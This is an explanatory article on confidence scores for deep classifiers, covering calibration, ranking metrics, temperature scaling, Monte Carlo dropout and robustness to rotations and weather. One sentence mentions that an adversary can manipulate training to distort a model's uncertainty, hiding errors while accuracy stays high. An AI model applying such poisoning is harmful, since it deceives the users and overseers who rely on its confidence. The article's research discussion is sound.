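# Confidence estimation for deep networks and whether it captures robustness to natural input variation

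## What do confidence and robustness to natural variation mean?

Confidence estimation assigns a number to each prediction of a machine-learning model, which should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. It matters for deep networks (models that pass an input through many layers of learned arithmetic) because they return an answer for every input, including inputs on which they do badly. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian detector has low confidence.

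Robustness, unlike confidence, is about whether a network's answer stays the same when the input changes. If the camera tilts slightly or fog comes down, a network that labeled a picture "bird" may label it "airplane". In *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (2020, published at a software-engineering conference in 2021), Zhong, Tian and Ray argue that the usual confidence estimators do not measure this. Whether they are right depends largely on how we define "confidence" and "robustness".

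### From a photograph to a confidence score

Take a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, and give it a picture of a bird. The last layer of the network produces one raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

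Suppose the logits are 4 for bird, 2 for airplane and 1 for cat, with the other seven classes low enough to ignore. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts "bird". The largest probability, 0.84, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The margin is the gap between the top two logits, here 2. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

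*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) did much to make MSP the standard baseline confidence score. Nothing in the softmax formula ties its outputs to how often the network is right, even though they look like probabilities. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it returned a predicted class probability of 91%. On CIFAR-10, wrong predictions had an average MSP of 80%. The baseline is still useful because wrong predictions tended to score lower than right ones.

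What should a score estimate, then? Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write the target as

$$\eta_h(x) = \Pr\big(h(x) = Y \mid X = x\big),$$

the probability that the prediction $h(x)$ matches the true label $Y$, given the input $x$. For a sharp photograph this is close to 0 or 1, since the thing in the picture plainly is or is not a bird. It takes values in between when the picture itself leaves the label open, as a smudge of a few dozen pixels may. The definition contains the input $x$ as it stands and no altered copy of it. A score could hit this target exactly for every photograph in a collection, and it would still be a further question what happens when somebody rotates one of them.

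### Calibration and ranking

Researchers judge confidence scores in two main ways. The first asks whether the numbers are correct as numbers. Guo and colleagues call a network perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions made with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ is right: of 100 predictions at 0.8, 80 should be correct. To measure the departure from this ideal they use the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the size of the bin:

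$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions fall in a bin with average confidence 0.95, and 54 of them (90%) are right. The other 40 fall in a bin with average confidence 0.70, and 24 of them (60%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. The choice of bins affects the result because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can cancel out. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, a common choice that *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) adopted from them in its comparison of 523 image classifiers. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) note in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that, whatever bins they use, nobody can estimate the underlying error with guaranteed accuracy without assumptions about the data. They propose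 a substitute measure that compares points with neighboring predicted probabilities.

A perfectly calibrated score can still be useless for finding errors. A network that is right 90% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.9 has an ECE of zero, but its wrong predictions score the same as its right ones. Researchers therefore also measure how well a score ranks right predictions above wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.93 for MSP on CIFAR-10, where wrong predictions had an average confidence of 80%.

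Selective classification depends on how well confidence ranks predictions, because the system accepts those above a confidence threshold and declines or defers the rest. The share it accepts is the coverage, and the error rate among accepted predictions is the selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold. In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) plot this curve for a network trained on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. The network errs on about 29% of images when every prediction is accepted, and on about 6% when only the more confident half are. With a perfect ranking, there would be no errors up to a coverage of 71%, the share of images the network classifies correctly.

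Geifman and colleagues summarize the curve by the area under it, AURC, which is the average selective risk over all thresholds. A toy case shows how it works. Five predictions, ordered from most to least confident, turn out right, right, wrong, right, wrong. As the threshold falls and lets them in one at a time, the selective risk runs 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 2/5, for an AURC of about 0.20. With both errors at the bottom it would be 0.13. (The AUROC of the original order is 5/6, because a right prediction beats a wrong one in five of the six possible pairs.)

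Lower AURC is better, but the measure penalises errors much more when they rank near the top. An error in first place counts in every average, including the early ones, which cover very few predictions. In the toy case it would add eleven times as much to the AURC as an error in last place. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) considers this weight on high-confidence failures excessive. It proposes dividing the number of errors by the total number of predictions at every threshold, which reduces the ratio to five. It also notes that AUROC ignores the classifier's accuracy, so a poor classifier with well-ordered errors can get a high AUROC.

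Calibration and ranking are separate properties in practice as well as in theory, so calling confidence scores "good" is ambiguous even before considering natural input variation. Rabanser and Papernot found that recalibration that only stretches or compresses the confidence scale improves calibration but leaves the ranking nearly unchanged. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), the method with the lowest overall calibration error made AUROC worse in most cases. For language models, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the correlation between ECE and AUROC is generally low and sometimes close to zero.

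### Natural variation

A natural variation is a change to the input that can happen without an adversary and doesn't change the correct answer. For their image classifiers, Zhong and colleagues rotated each picture by a random angle of up to 30 degrees either way and shifted it by up to 3 pixels (about a tenth of the picture's width) in each direction. For driving scenes, they added rain and fog. The permitted range of variation depends on the task, because a bird tilted by 30 degrees is still a bird, but a 6 turned upside down is a 9.

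Adversarial perturbation is different in kind. In the standard setting, which Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, lay out, an attacker looks for the small change $\delta$ that hurts the network most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \ell(x + \delta,\, y)$$

Here $\ell$ is the network's loss on the true label $y$, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change, which is usually too small to see. Rotating a photograph, by contrast, changes many pixels, some of them by a lot, so the rotated image lies far outside any small ball around the original, though a person would hardly call it a different picture. An attacker also picks the worst-case change, whereas changes caused by weather or a camera's mounting are not chosen to make the network fail. A natural change such as rotation can still be adversarial if someone searches for the most damaging angle.

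Distribution shift is harder to distinguish from natural variation, and Robey and colleagues treat changes in weather and lighting as shifts in the data distribution. But distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use, whereas natural variation is a difference between one input and altered copies of it. Either can occur without the other. Zhong and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks on images randomly shifted by up to 2 pixels, so moving a test image by one pixel produces a natural variation with almost no distribution shift. When a hospital starts sending scans of a new group of patients, the distribution shifts, but the new scans are not altered copies of earlier ones.

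### Neighbor accuracy and neighbor consistency

Zhong and colleagues call the naturally varied versions of an input its neighbors. Neighbor accuracy is the share of the input and its neighbors that the network classifies correctly. In their example, the network correctly classifies an original image and four of its five neighbors, so the neighbor accuracy is 5/6, or 83.3%. An input is a weak point if its neighbor accuracy is below a chosen cutoff and a strong point if it is above the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.75, the input in this example is a strong point. Zhong and colleagues also show two bird images from the same test set. The network classifies both original images correctly, but one has a neighbor accuracy of 1 and the other has 0.49. The network misclassifies rotated copies of the second bird as airplane, cat and dog.

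Since angles vary continuously, an image has infinitely many neighbors, and they have to be sampled. Zhong and colleagues used 50 per image for most of their work. If the true share is 0.75, a sample of that size has a standard error of about 0.06, so images near the cutoff can fall on either side of it by chance. Because the measure averages over random draws, an image that fails at one angle in fifty also counts as strong, although an attacker who can choose the angle would defeat it.

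Neighbor accuracy requires the correct label, which nobody has when the network is in use. Zhong and colleagues mention consistency as another possible definition of robustness and leave it for future work. The obvious way to define it is neighbor consistency, the share of neighbors that get the same prediction as the original, right or wrong. In the six-image example it is 4/5. If the network labels a picture of a cat and all five of its neighbors "dog", the neighbor consistency is 1 and the neighbor accuracy is 0.

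With $m$ neighbors the two measures have a simple relation. When the original prediction is right, agreeing with it and being right are the same thing, so

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1 + m \cdot \text{consistency}}{m + 1}.$$

When the original prediction is wrong, any neighbor that agrees with it must also be wrong, so accuracy can be at most $m(1 - \text{consistency})/(m+1)$. High consistency then implies low accuracy. The choice between the two measures therefore matters little for correctly classified images but a great deal for misclassified ones.

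Robustness can also refer to the stability of the confidence score. Tilting a photograph of a bird may leave the predicted label unchanged but lower its MSP from 0.95 to 0.55. A system with a threshold of 0.8 would then accept the upright photograph but decline the tilted one.

### The claim of 2021

The claim about confidence takes up one sentence of the paper by Zhong and colleagues, in the discussion of related work. They grant that existing methods supply a confidence measure for an input or for its adversarial variants, and object that "they do not check its natural robustness property". The sentence is aimed at seven works, which have less in common than one might expect:

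- Yarin Gal's thesis *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), and the paper by Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani (2016) on Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network several times with random units switched off and looks at the spread of the answers.
- Batch-norm sampling, by Teye, Azizpour and Smith (2018), which gets a similar spread from the random batches used in one kind of network layer.
- Guo and colleagues on calibration.
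- The Trust Score of Jiang, Kim and Gupta (2018), which compares an input's distance to training examples of the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class.
- RIO, by Qiu, Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2020), which fits a second model to the errors of the network.
- Attribution-based confidence, by Jha and colleagues (2019), which alters features of the input according to their contribution to the prediction and counts how often the label holds.

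One can read the objection as a claim about procedure, namely that these methods never run the network on rotated, shifted or foggy copies of the input. The descriptions of the methods are enough to check this claim, and it looks broadly right. Dropout and batch-norm sampling vary the network and hold the input fixed. Attribution-based confidence is a partial exception because it does alter the input, though not in ways that a camera or the weather would.

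The claim is more interesting as a prediction that these methods' scores fail to tell robust inputs from fragile ones, but this does not follow from the fact that the methods do not look at varied inputs. Zhong and colleagues found that weak points tend to lie near the boundaries between classes in the network's internal features, and one of their detectors flags weak points from the features of a single unaltered image. One pass through the network therefore evidently provides some information about robustness, and how much of it a given confidence score captures is an empirical question. The experiment that accompanied the claim tested only a cutoff on the network's plain prediction confidence.

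Neighbor accuracy counts the original image among the six, and a misclassified original often has misclassified neighbors. A confidence score that only detects errors on the original images will therefore seem somewhat able to predict weak points. A cleaner test of the predictive claim is to take only the images that the network classifies correctly and check whether confidence separates the robust ones from the fragile ones.

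An input can have both confidence and robustness, only one of them, or neither. A bird in profile against a clear sky, with an MSP of 0.99 and the right label at every angle, has both. A brown smudge that scores 0.4 for frog and 0.35 for cat, and whose label changes with each small shift, has neither. A picture that scores 0.55 for deer and 0.45 for horse, but is correctly labeled deer at every angle, has robustness without confidence. In one of the CIFAR-10 networks that Zhong and colleagues tested, 206 images fell below the confidence cutoff but were strong points. A bird that scores 0.98 upright but is labeled an airplane at 20 degrees has confidence without robustness. Zhong and colleagues report many images like this, correctly classified with high confidence but weak, and a system that accepts predictions by their confidence would accept all of them.

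## How is confidence read from a network's output, and how does training change it?

The confidence scores that require the least computation are formulas applied to the logits from a single pass of one unaltered input through the network. Two images with the same logits therefore get the same score, even if rotation changes the predicted label of only one. Such a score can track robustness only to the extent that fragile inputs produce different logits from robust ones. How training affects the logits therefore matters as much as the choice of formula.

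### Scores from one set of logits

Take logits of 4, 1 and 0 in a three-class problem. Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the MSP is 0.936. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, compare MSP with other scores that use nothing beyond the logits:

- The margin is 3 here. A variant, the softmax margin, takes the gap between the two largest probabilities instead of the logits, here 0.89.
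- Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes. It is 0.27 here and would be 1.10 if all three classes were equally likely. Low entropy means high confidence, so the score is the entropy with its sign reversed.
- The maximum logit is the largest logit itself, here 4.

With two classes, MSP, margin and entropy put predictions in the same order, because all three depend only on the gap between the two logits. With more classes they can disagree. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives one image a top logit that is 7 above the other 999, which are all tied. The tied classes together receive almost half of the probability, so the MSP is only 0.52. On a second image the top logit is 1 above the runner-up and the rest are negligible, which gives an MSP of 0.73. MSP ranks the second image higher, but the margin ranks the first higher. The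 better order depends on whether the 999 low logits reflect real doubt about the first image.

The maximum logit differs from the others in another way. It depends on the overall level of the logits, which the other scores ignore.

MSP has the strongest theoretical justification. If the softmax probabilities equaled the true class probabilities given the input, MSP would be exactly the probability that the prediction is right, and no other score could rank predictions better. Cattelan and Silva trace this result to Chow (1970). Real networks don't meet this condition, so in practice it matters how far their softmax probabilities are from the true ones.

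In an early study, published in 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.97 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10, and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. The ranking got worse as the task got harder, with test error rising from 1.7% on MNIST to 20.7% on CIFAR-100. The average MSP of wrong predictions was 86% on MNIST and 66% on CIFAR-100, so the network with the best ranking also had the most confident errors. MSP also detected errors on text, with an AUROC of 0.96 for a network tagging parts of speech in newspaper articles, 0.89 for a simpler network tagging tweets, and 0.82 for a linear classifier judging whether film reviews were positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score close to entropy, the distance of the output from a uniform distribution, and its results were similar to those of MSP.

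### Why networks became overconfident

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true. They compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet, a network whose shortcuts carry signals past groups of layers. On CIFAR-100, LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

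To look for the reasons, they varied one feature of the networks at a time:

- **Depth and width.** They trained ResNets on CIFAR-100 with more and more layers at 64 filters per layer, and then with more and more filters at 14 layers. Calibration error grew substantially in both series, although larger networks can classify more accurately.
- **Batch normalization.** This technique rescales the values inside a network using the statistics of each training batch. Adding it to a six-layer convolutional network slightly improved accuracy and worsened calibration, whether the learning rate was high or low.
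- **Weight decay.** This is a penalty on large weights, which had gone out of fashion by 2017. In a 110-layer ResNet, stronger weight decay kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best.

Guo and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism linking these features to miscalibration, though they don't claim that the features cause it. The usual training loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the right class. Once a large network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident. Raising $p_y$ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing any prediction. On new images, some predictions are wrong, and extra confidence in those increases the loss. In one training run on CIFAR-100, the test loss rose late in training because the probabilities got worse, even though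 the test error fell from 29% to 27%.

This mechanism has no evident connection to robustness. Larger logits raise a prediction's confidence whether or not the prediction would change if the input were rotated.

### Temperature scaling

If the logits are too large, the obvious remedy is to shrink them. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before softmax:

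$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

For logits of 4, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 leaves the MSP at 0.936. A temperature of 2 turns the logits into 2, 0.5 and 0, with exponentials of about 7.39, 1.65 and 1, and the MSP drops to 0.736. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the probabilities. Guo and colleagues choose $T$ after training, by minimizing the same loss $-\log p_y$ on labeled images not used in training. Dividing by $T$ never changes which logit is largest, so the predictions stay the same, including those for rotated or foggy copies. Accuracy and robustness are therefore unchanged.

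They tested the method on six image collections and three text collections. The text classifiers included deep averaging networks, which average the vectors of the words in a document and pass the result through a few layers. These are some of their calibration errors:

| Data | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
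| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet-32 | 15.00% | 2.32% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes of photographs) | DenseNet-161 | 6.28% | 1.99% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Deep averaging network | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters news | Deep averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% |

Temperature scaling failed to improve calibration only on Reuters, where the calibration error was already below 1%. More flexible corrections did no better on images. Matrix scaling, which learns a full linear map of the logits, overfits when there are many classes and raised the calibration error of the CIFAR-100 ResNet-110 from 16.53% to 25.49%. Vector scaling learns a separate factor for each class, but the factors came out nearly equal, so a single wrong scale for the logits accounted for most of the miscalibration in these networks.

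Temperature scaling doesn't change any prediction, but it can change how images rank by confidence. In the example with 1,000 classes, the second image had the higher MSP, 0.73 to 0.52. At a temperature of 0.5, the first image has an MSP of 0.999 and the second 0.88, so the order reverses. A low temperature widens the gaps between logits until the 999 low ones have little effect, and MSP then orders images much as the margin does.

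This may explain why two studies seem to disagree about temperature scaling. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, a comparison of 523 ImageNet classifiers by Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, found that it improved AUROC for most of them. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, by Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), found that it made error detection slightly worse, and that even a temperature chosen on the test images gave a negligible gain. In the larger comparison, the classifiers that benefited tended to have fitted temperatures below 1, while those with temperatures above 1 tended to lose AUROC. Overconfident networks need a temperature above 1, so the two results are compatible if most of the networks Zhu and colleagues tested were overconfident, as conventionally trained networks tended to be in 2017.

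### What newer architectures changed

The finding that larger and more accurate networks are worse calibrated does not hold in general. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Two families that use no convolutions were among the best calibrated. These were the Vision Transformer (ViT), which adapts an architecture designed for language, and MLP-Mixer, which consists of fully connected layers. Both were also highly accurate, and they remained among the best calibrated after temperature scaling.

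Within most families, the larger networks still had somewhat higher calibration error, but they were also more accurate. At equal accuracy, ViT was better calibrated than BiT, a family built on ResNets, and changing the size of the BiT network or the amount of pretraining data did not close the gap. Versions of one BiT network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images had calibration errors of 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% after temperature scaling. Longer pretraining made BiT more accurate but worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues conclude that architecture is a major factor and speculate that the assumptions about spatial structure built into convolutions play a part.

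They reach this conclusion by elimination, and the results of Galil and colleagues suggest it is incomplete. Some ViTs beat every other type of network at both ranking and calibration, but others with similar architectures did not. The difference came from the training procedure, though nobody could say which part of it was responsible. Some of the best ViTs had no pretraining, and some of the disappointing ones were trained with plenty of data and strong augmentation.

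In the same comparison, the correlation between calibration error and the number of parameters was close to zero over all 523 classifiers. Within a family it was usually strong, but its sign depended on the family. In the DLA family, calibration error rose with size while AUROC improved. Both trends were reversed in the XCiT family. The trend that Guo and colleagues saw in ResNets was real, but it doesn't hold for deep networks in general.

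These differences are large enough to matter in practice. The best ViT reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of ImageNet images it was most confident about. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a convolutional network, did not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage. A smaller ViT, though less accurate overall than EfficientNet-V2-XL, stayed above 95% at every coverage below 50%.

Galil and colleagues compared training methods using pairs of networks that differed only in the method under study. Knowledge distillation improved AUROC in almost every pair and gave the largest median gain, ahead of adversarial training and pretraining on a larger dataset. In distillation, a network (the student) learns to match the output probabilities of another network (the teacher), in addition to or instead of the plain labels. Distillation improved AUROC even when the teacher was much worse than the student at both ranking and calibration,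 and why this happens is an open question.

### When better calibration worsens the ranking

Temperature scaling works on a finished network. Other methods improve calibration during training, and Zhu and colleagues tested what they do to error detection. Three of them are in wide use:

- **Label smoothing** replaces the target probability of 1 for the right class with something lower. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the right class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the right logit exceeds the others by $\ln(0.91/0.01) \approx 4.5$, and a larger gap makes it worse.
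- **Mixup** trains on weighted averages of two images and gives each average the same mixture of labels. A blend of 70% bird and 30% truck has targets of 0.7 and 0.3.
- **Focal loss** multiplies the usual loss by $(1-p_y)^\gamma$, which reduces the weight of examples the network already classifies confidently. With $\gamma = 2$, an example at 0.9 keeps only 1% of its weight.

Mixup, label smoothing and focal loss all reduce overconfidence. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, mixup lowered the calibration error from 4.14% to 2.97%, and focal loss lowered it to 1.60%. But the AUROC for detecting errors fell from 0.908 to 0.869 with mixup and to 0.819 with label smoothing, while focal loss left it almost unchanged at 0.907. The other architectures showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10, as did a smaller ResNet on ImageNet.

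Zhu and colleagues plotted the confidence of correct and incorrect predictions separately and found that label smoothing made the two groups overlap more. It lowered the confidence of correct predictions, which brought average confidence into line with accuracy but made errors harder to pick out.

The damage varies, though. On CIFAR-100, label smoothing lowered the ResNet-110's AUROC by only about two points, and mixup lowered it by about one. On CIFAR-10, a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct predictions also accepted 41% of the errors with mixup, compared with 45% without it. If that difference is not noise from averaging only three training runs, someone who needs that particular threshold could reasonably prefer mixup.

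The follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), reports that many methods for detecting inputs outside the training classes do similar harm. Both papers propose looking for flat minima, which are settings of the weights where small changes to the weights barely increase the loss. Training for flat minima lowered confidence in wrong predictions while maintaining it in correct ones. The resulting network won't necessarily tolerate changes to the image, though, because flatness concerns changes to the weights.

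A poor ranking can often be repaired without retraining. Cattelan and Silva studied 84 ImageNet classifiers, including EfficientNet-V2-XL. Their best method subtracts the mean logit $\mu$, divides by the length of the resulting vector, and takes the largest entry:

$$s(x) = \frac{\max_k z_k - \mu}{\left(\sum_k |z_k - \mu|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

The exponent $p$ is tuned on a small set of labeled images, and fewer than 500 were enough on ImageNet. A large $p$ reduces the influence of the many low logits. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number does not change the score. With $p = 2$, for example, logits of (4, 1, 0) and (8, 2, 0) both score 0.79, although their MSPs are 0.936 and 0.997.

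To compare classifiers of different accuracy, Cattelan and Silva rescale AURC so that 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, MSP scored 0.44, and fitting a temperature in the usual way improved this to 0.35. The plain margin, which needs no fitting, scored 0.19, and the normalized score reached 0.17. Before the repair, the network's error rate was at least 5% at every coverage. Afterwards, its error rate was 2% on the most confident 55% of images.

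Of the 84 classifiers, 58 improved noticeably. For the other 26, MSP was already about as good as any score computed from the logits. One of these was VGG16, an older convolutional network, for which the margin was worse than MSP. After the repairs, a classifier's accuracy almost completely determined its performance at selective classification. EfficientNet-V2-XL's logits did contain useful information about its errors, but MSP was a poor way to extract it.

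Cattelan and Silva found that the classifiers with poor rankings tended to be underconfident, whereas Guo and colleagues had described overconfidence. These networks gave too much probability to implausible classes, as in the example of the 999 tied logits. Label smoothing and mixup are plausible causes because both train on softened labels, but Cattelan and Silva had not established the cause. The repair also did little to improve calibration, even in a version that outputs probabilities.

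In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) attributes the gap between a selective classifier and a perfect one to five sources of error, and calibration alone cannot remove the ranking errors.

A higher AUROC does not guarantee better decisions either. In *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. They score each connected region of one predicted class and count it as a failure if it overlaps no true region of that class. In one system, a score that combined the spread of the softmax probabilities with the size of the region had an AUROC of 0.8420, against 0.8375 for a rival. But when they discarded the 10% of regions that each score ranked lowest, the failure rate among the remaining regions was 24.71% for the combined score and 24.46% for the rival.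 The difference is small and may arise partly because the AUROC pools all regions while the failure rate gives each image equal weight. Across all their systems and datasets, they could not establish that the combined score retained fewer failures than a direct ranking by the rival's failure probabilities.

### Training with and without varied inputs

For robustness, what matters most about a training method is whether it shows the network altered inputs. Weight decay, label smoothing and focal loss don't. They change the penalty for a given output, or for given weights, and the network sees the same images as before. They may still affect robustness indirectly, through the features the network learns, but nothing in them compares a picture with its rotated copy. (A penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the input is an intermediate case, since it acts on the surroundings of each image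 without sampling them.)

Distillation and losses that train a rejection option also need no altered inputs. The simplest rejection loss is 1 for a wrong answer and $c$ for declining to answer. If the network's answer is right with probability $\eta$, answering has an expected loss of $1 - \eta$, so declining is better whenever $\eta < 1 - c$. With $c = 0.2$, the network should decline when $\eta$ is below 0.8. The ideal rule therefore depends on the probability that the prediction for the unaltered input is right, which is also what MSP is meant to estimate. Under this rule, the network should accept an image it classifies correctly when upright, even if rotating the image would change the prediction.

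Methods such as SelectiveNet (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) train the classifier and the rejection rule together, often with an extra output that supplies the confidence. Cattelan and Silva cite a finding by Feng and colleagues (2023) that, for some of the leading methods, discarding this output after training and using MSP instead improved selective classification. In those cases, the methods' benefit came from how their training loss changed the classifier.

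Rabanser shows that an adversary can also use training to distort a model's uncertainty, hiding errors or denying service to some users while accuracy remains high. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the confidence scores are reliable.

Data augmentation does present varied inputs. It trains the network on transformed copies $t_1(x), \dots, t_m(x)$ of each image with the original label, and so minimizes

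$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p_y\big(t_i(x)\big).$$

This average is low only if the network gives the right class a high probability on the copies too. So when the transformations are natural variations, augmentation directly raises neighbor accuracy on the training images. Many supposedly plain networks were already trained this way to some extent. Hendrycks and Gimpel used mirrored and cropped images for CIFAR, and Guo and colleagues used augmentation in their weight-decay experiment.

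Augmentation can improve robustness without making confidence more useful for identifying the inputs that remain fragile. The averaged training loss has no term linking the network's confidence on an original image to whether it classifies the augmented copies correctly. The CIFAR-10 networks of Zhong and colleagues were trained on randomly shifted images, yet they still classified many weak points with high confidence.

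There is little evidence on how ordinary augmentation affects confidence itself. Galil and colleagues examined the augmentations used to train the ViTs in their comparison and found no pattern that explained why some were successful. They think advanced augmentation is unlikely to be part of the explanation.

Mixup is a form of augmentation because it alters the inputs, but its blends are not natural variations. Cameras don't produce pictures that are 70% bird and 30% truck, and blending changes the correct label as well as the image. Mixup trains the network to change its output gradually from one class to another along the line between two photographs. A rotated bird generally doesn't lie on such a line, so any benefit for rotation would have to come from a general smoothing of the network's output.

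## What does disagreement among randomized versions of a network measure?

Monte Carlo dropout, batch-norm sampling and deep ensembles run the same unchanged input through several versions of a network and use the variation in the outputs to estimate confidence. A single pass through one network would not show this variation. If slightly different networks trained on the same images disagree, the prediction depends partly on accidents of training, which is a reason to trust it less.

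### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a training technique that sets a random selection of the network's units to zero at each step, to discourage the network from relying on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off at test time, so all units are active, with their weights scaled down to compensate, and a given input always produces the same output.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, keep dropout on at test time:

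1. Take a network already trained with dropout.
2. Switch off a random selection of units, with the same probabilities as in training, and run the input through what remains.
3. Repeat this $T$ times on the same input, with a fresh selection each time.
4. Use the average of the $T$ outputs as the prediction and their spread as the uncertainty.

The averaged prediction is

$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(x; w_t),$$

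where $w_t$ stands for the weights that remain active in pass $t$.

Suppose three passes on a two-class problem give logit gaps of 15, 5 and −5. Using the network in the ordinary way is roughly equivalent to taking the average gap, 5, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.993. But the three passes separately give probabilities of 1.000, 0.993 and 0.007, which average only 0.667. The single figure of 0.993 does not show that one version of the network was almost certain of the other class. Gal and Ghahramani expect this especially for inputs far from the training data, where a single network can extrapolate to an unjustified probability near 1.

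Gal and Ghahramani describe their method as recovering information that ordinary use of a network discards. A Bayesian treatment of a network keeps a probability distribution over all sets of weights, called the posterior, instead of choosing a single best set. The posterior favors weights that fit the training data, and predictions are averaged over it. Nobody can compute this exactly for large networks, but Gal and Ghahramani show that training with dropout is mathematically equivalent to fitting an approximation to the posterior of a particular Bayesian model. On this account, a network trained with dropout already represents a distribution of networks, and switching off random units draws samples from it. Turning dropout off keeps roughly the mean of that distribution and discards the spread, which can be recovered without retraining.

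In one demonstration, they trained LeNet on the MNIST digits, with dropout before the last layer, and rotated an image of a 1 step by step to get 12 images. They ran each image through the network 100 times. The network labeled the first five images as 1, the next two as 5, and the last five as 7. For the middle images, the outputs for different classes overlapped widely from pass to pass, so the spread gave good reason to distrust the label 5.

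This shows that dropout can flag a rotated image when it arrives. It doesn't show that dropout can warn, from the first image, of what rotation will do. The network classified the first image with high confidence, and none of the 100 passes on it involved the other eleven. If those eleven counted as its neighbors, its neighbor accuracy would be 5/12, or 0.42, well below the 0.75 cutoff for a weak point. (Whether they should count depends on the angles, since a 1 tilted far enough stops looking like a 1.)

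### Batch-norm sampling

Many networks have no dropout but do have batch normalization, which offers another source of randomness. During training, each unit's input $h$ is standardized with the mean $\mu_B$ and standard deviation $\sigma_B$ of the current batch of images:

$$\hat h = \frac{h - \mu_B}{\sigma_B}$$

Batch normalization turns a value of 3 into 1 in a batch with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, but into 0.5 in a batch with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The network's output for a photograph of a bird therefore depends on the other photographs in its batch. After training, fixed averages over the training set replace the batch statistics, so the output no longer depends on the other photographs.

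Teye, Azizpour and Smith (2018), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation for Batch Normalized Deep Networks*, restore this randomness at test time. For each pass, they draw a random batch of training images and normalize the test input with that batch's means and standard deviations. They then average the outputs and measure their spread, as with dropout. They also give a Bayesian justification for the procedure, but for networks trained with weight decay it needs simplifying assumptions that the dropout result does not, such as uncorrelated units and large batches. Atanov, Ashukha and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Stochastic Batch Normalization*, developed a related method with an approximation that takes less computation.

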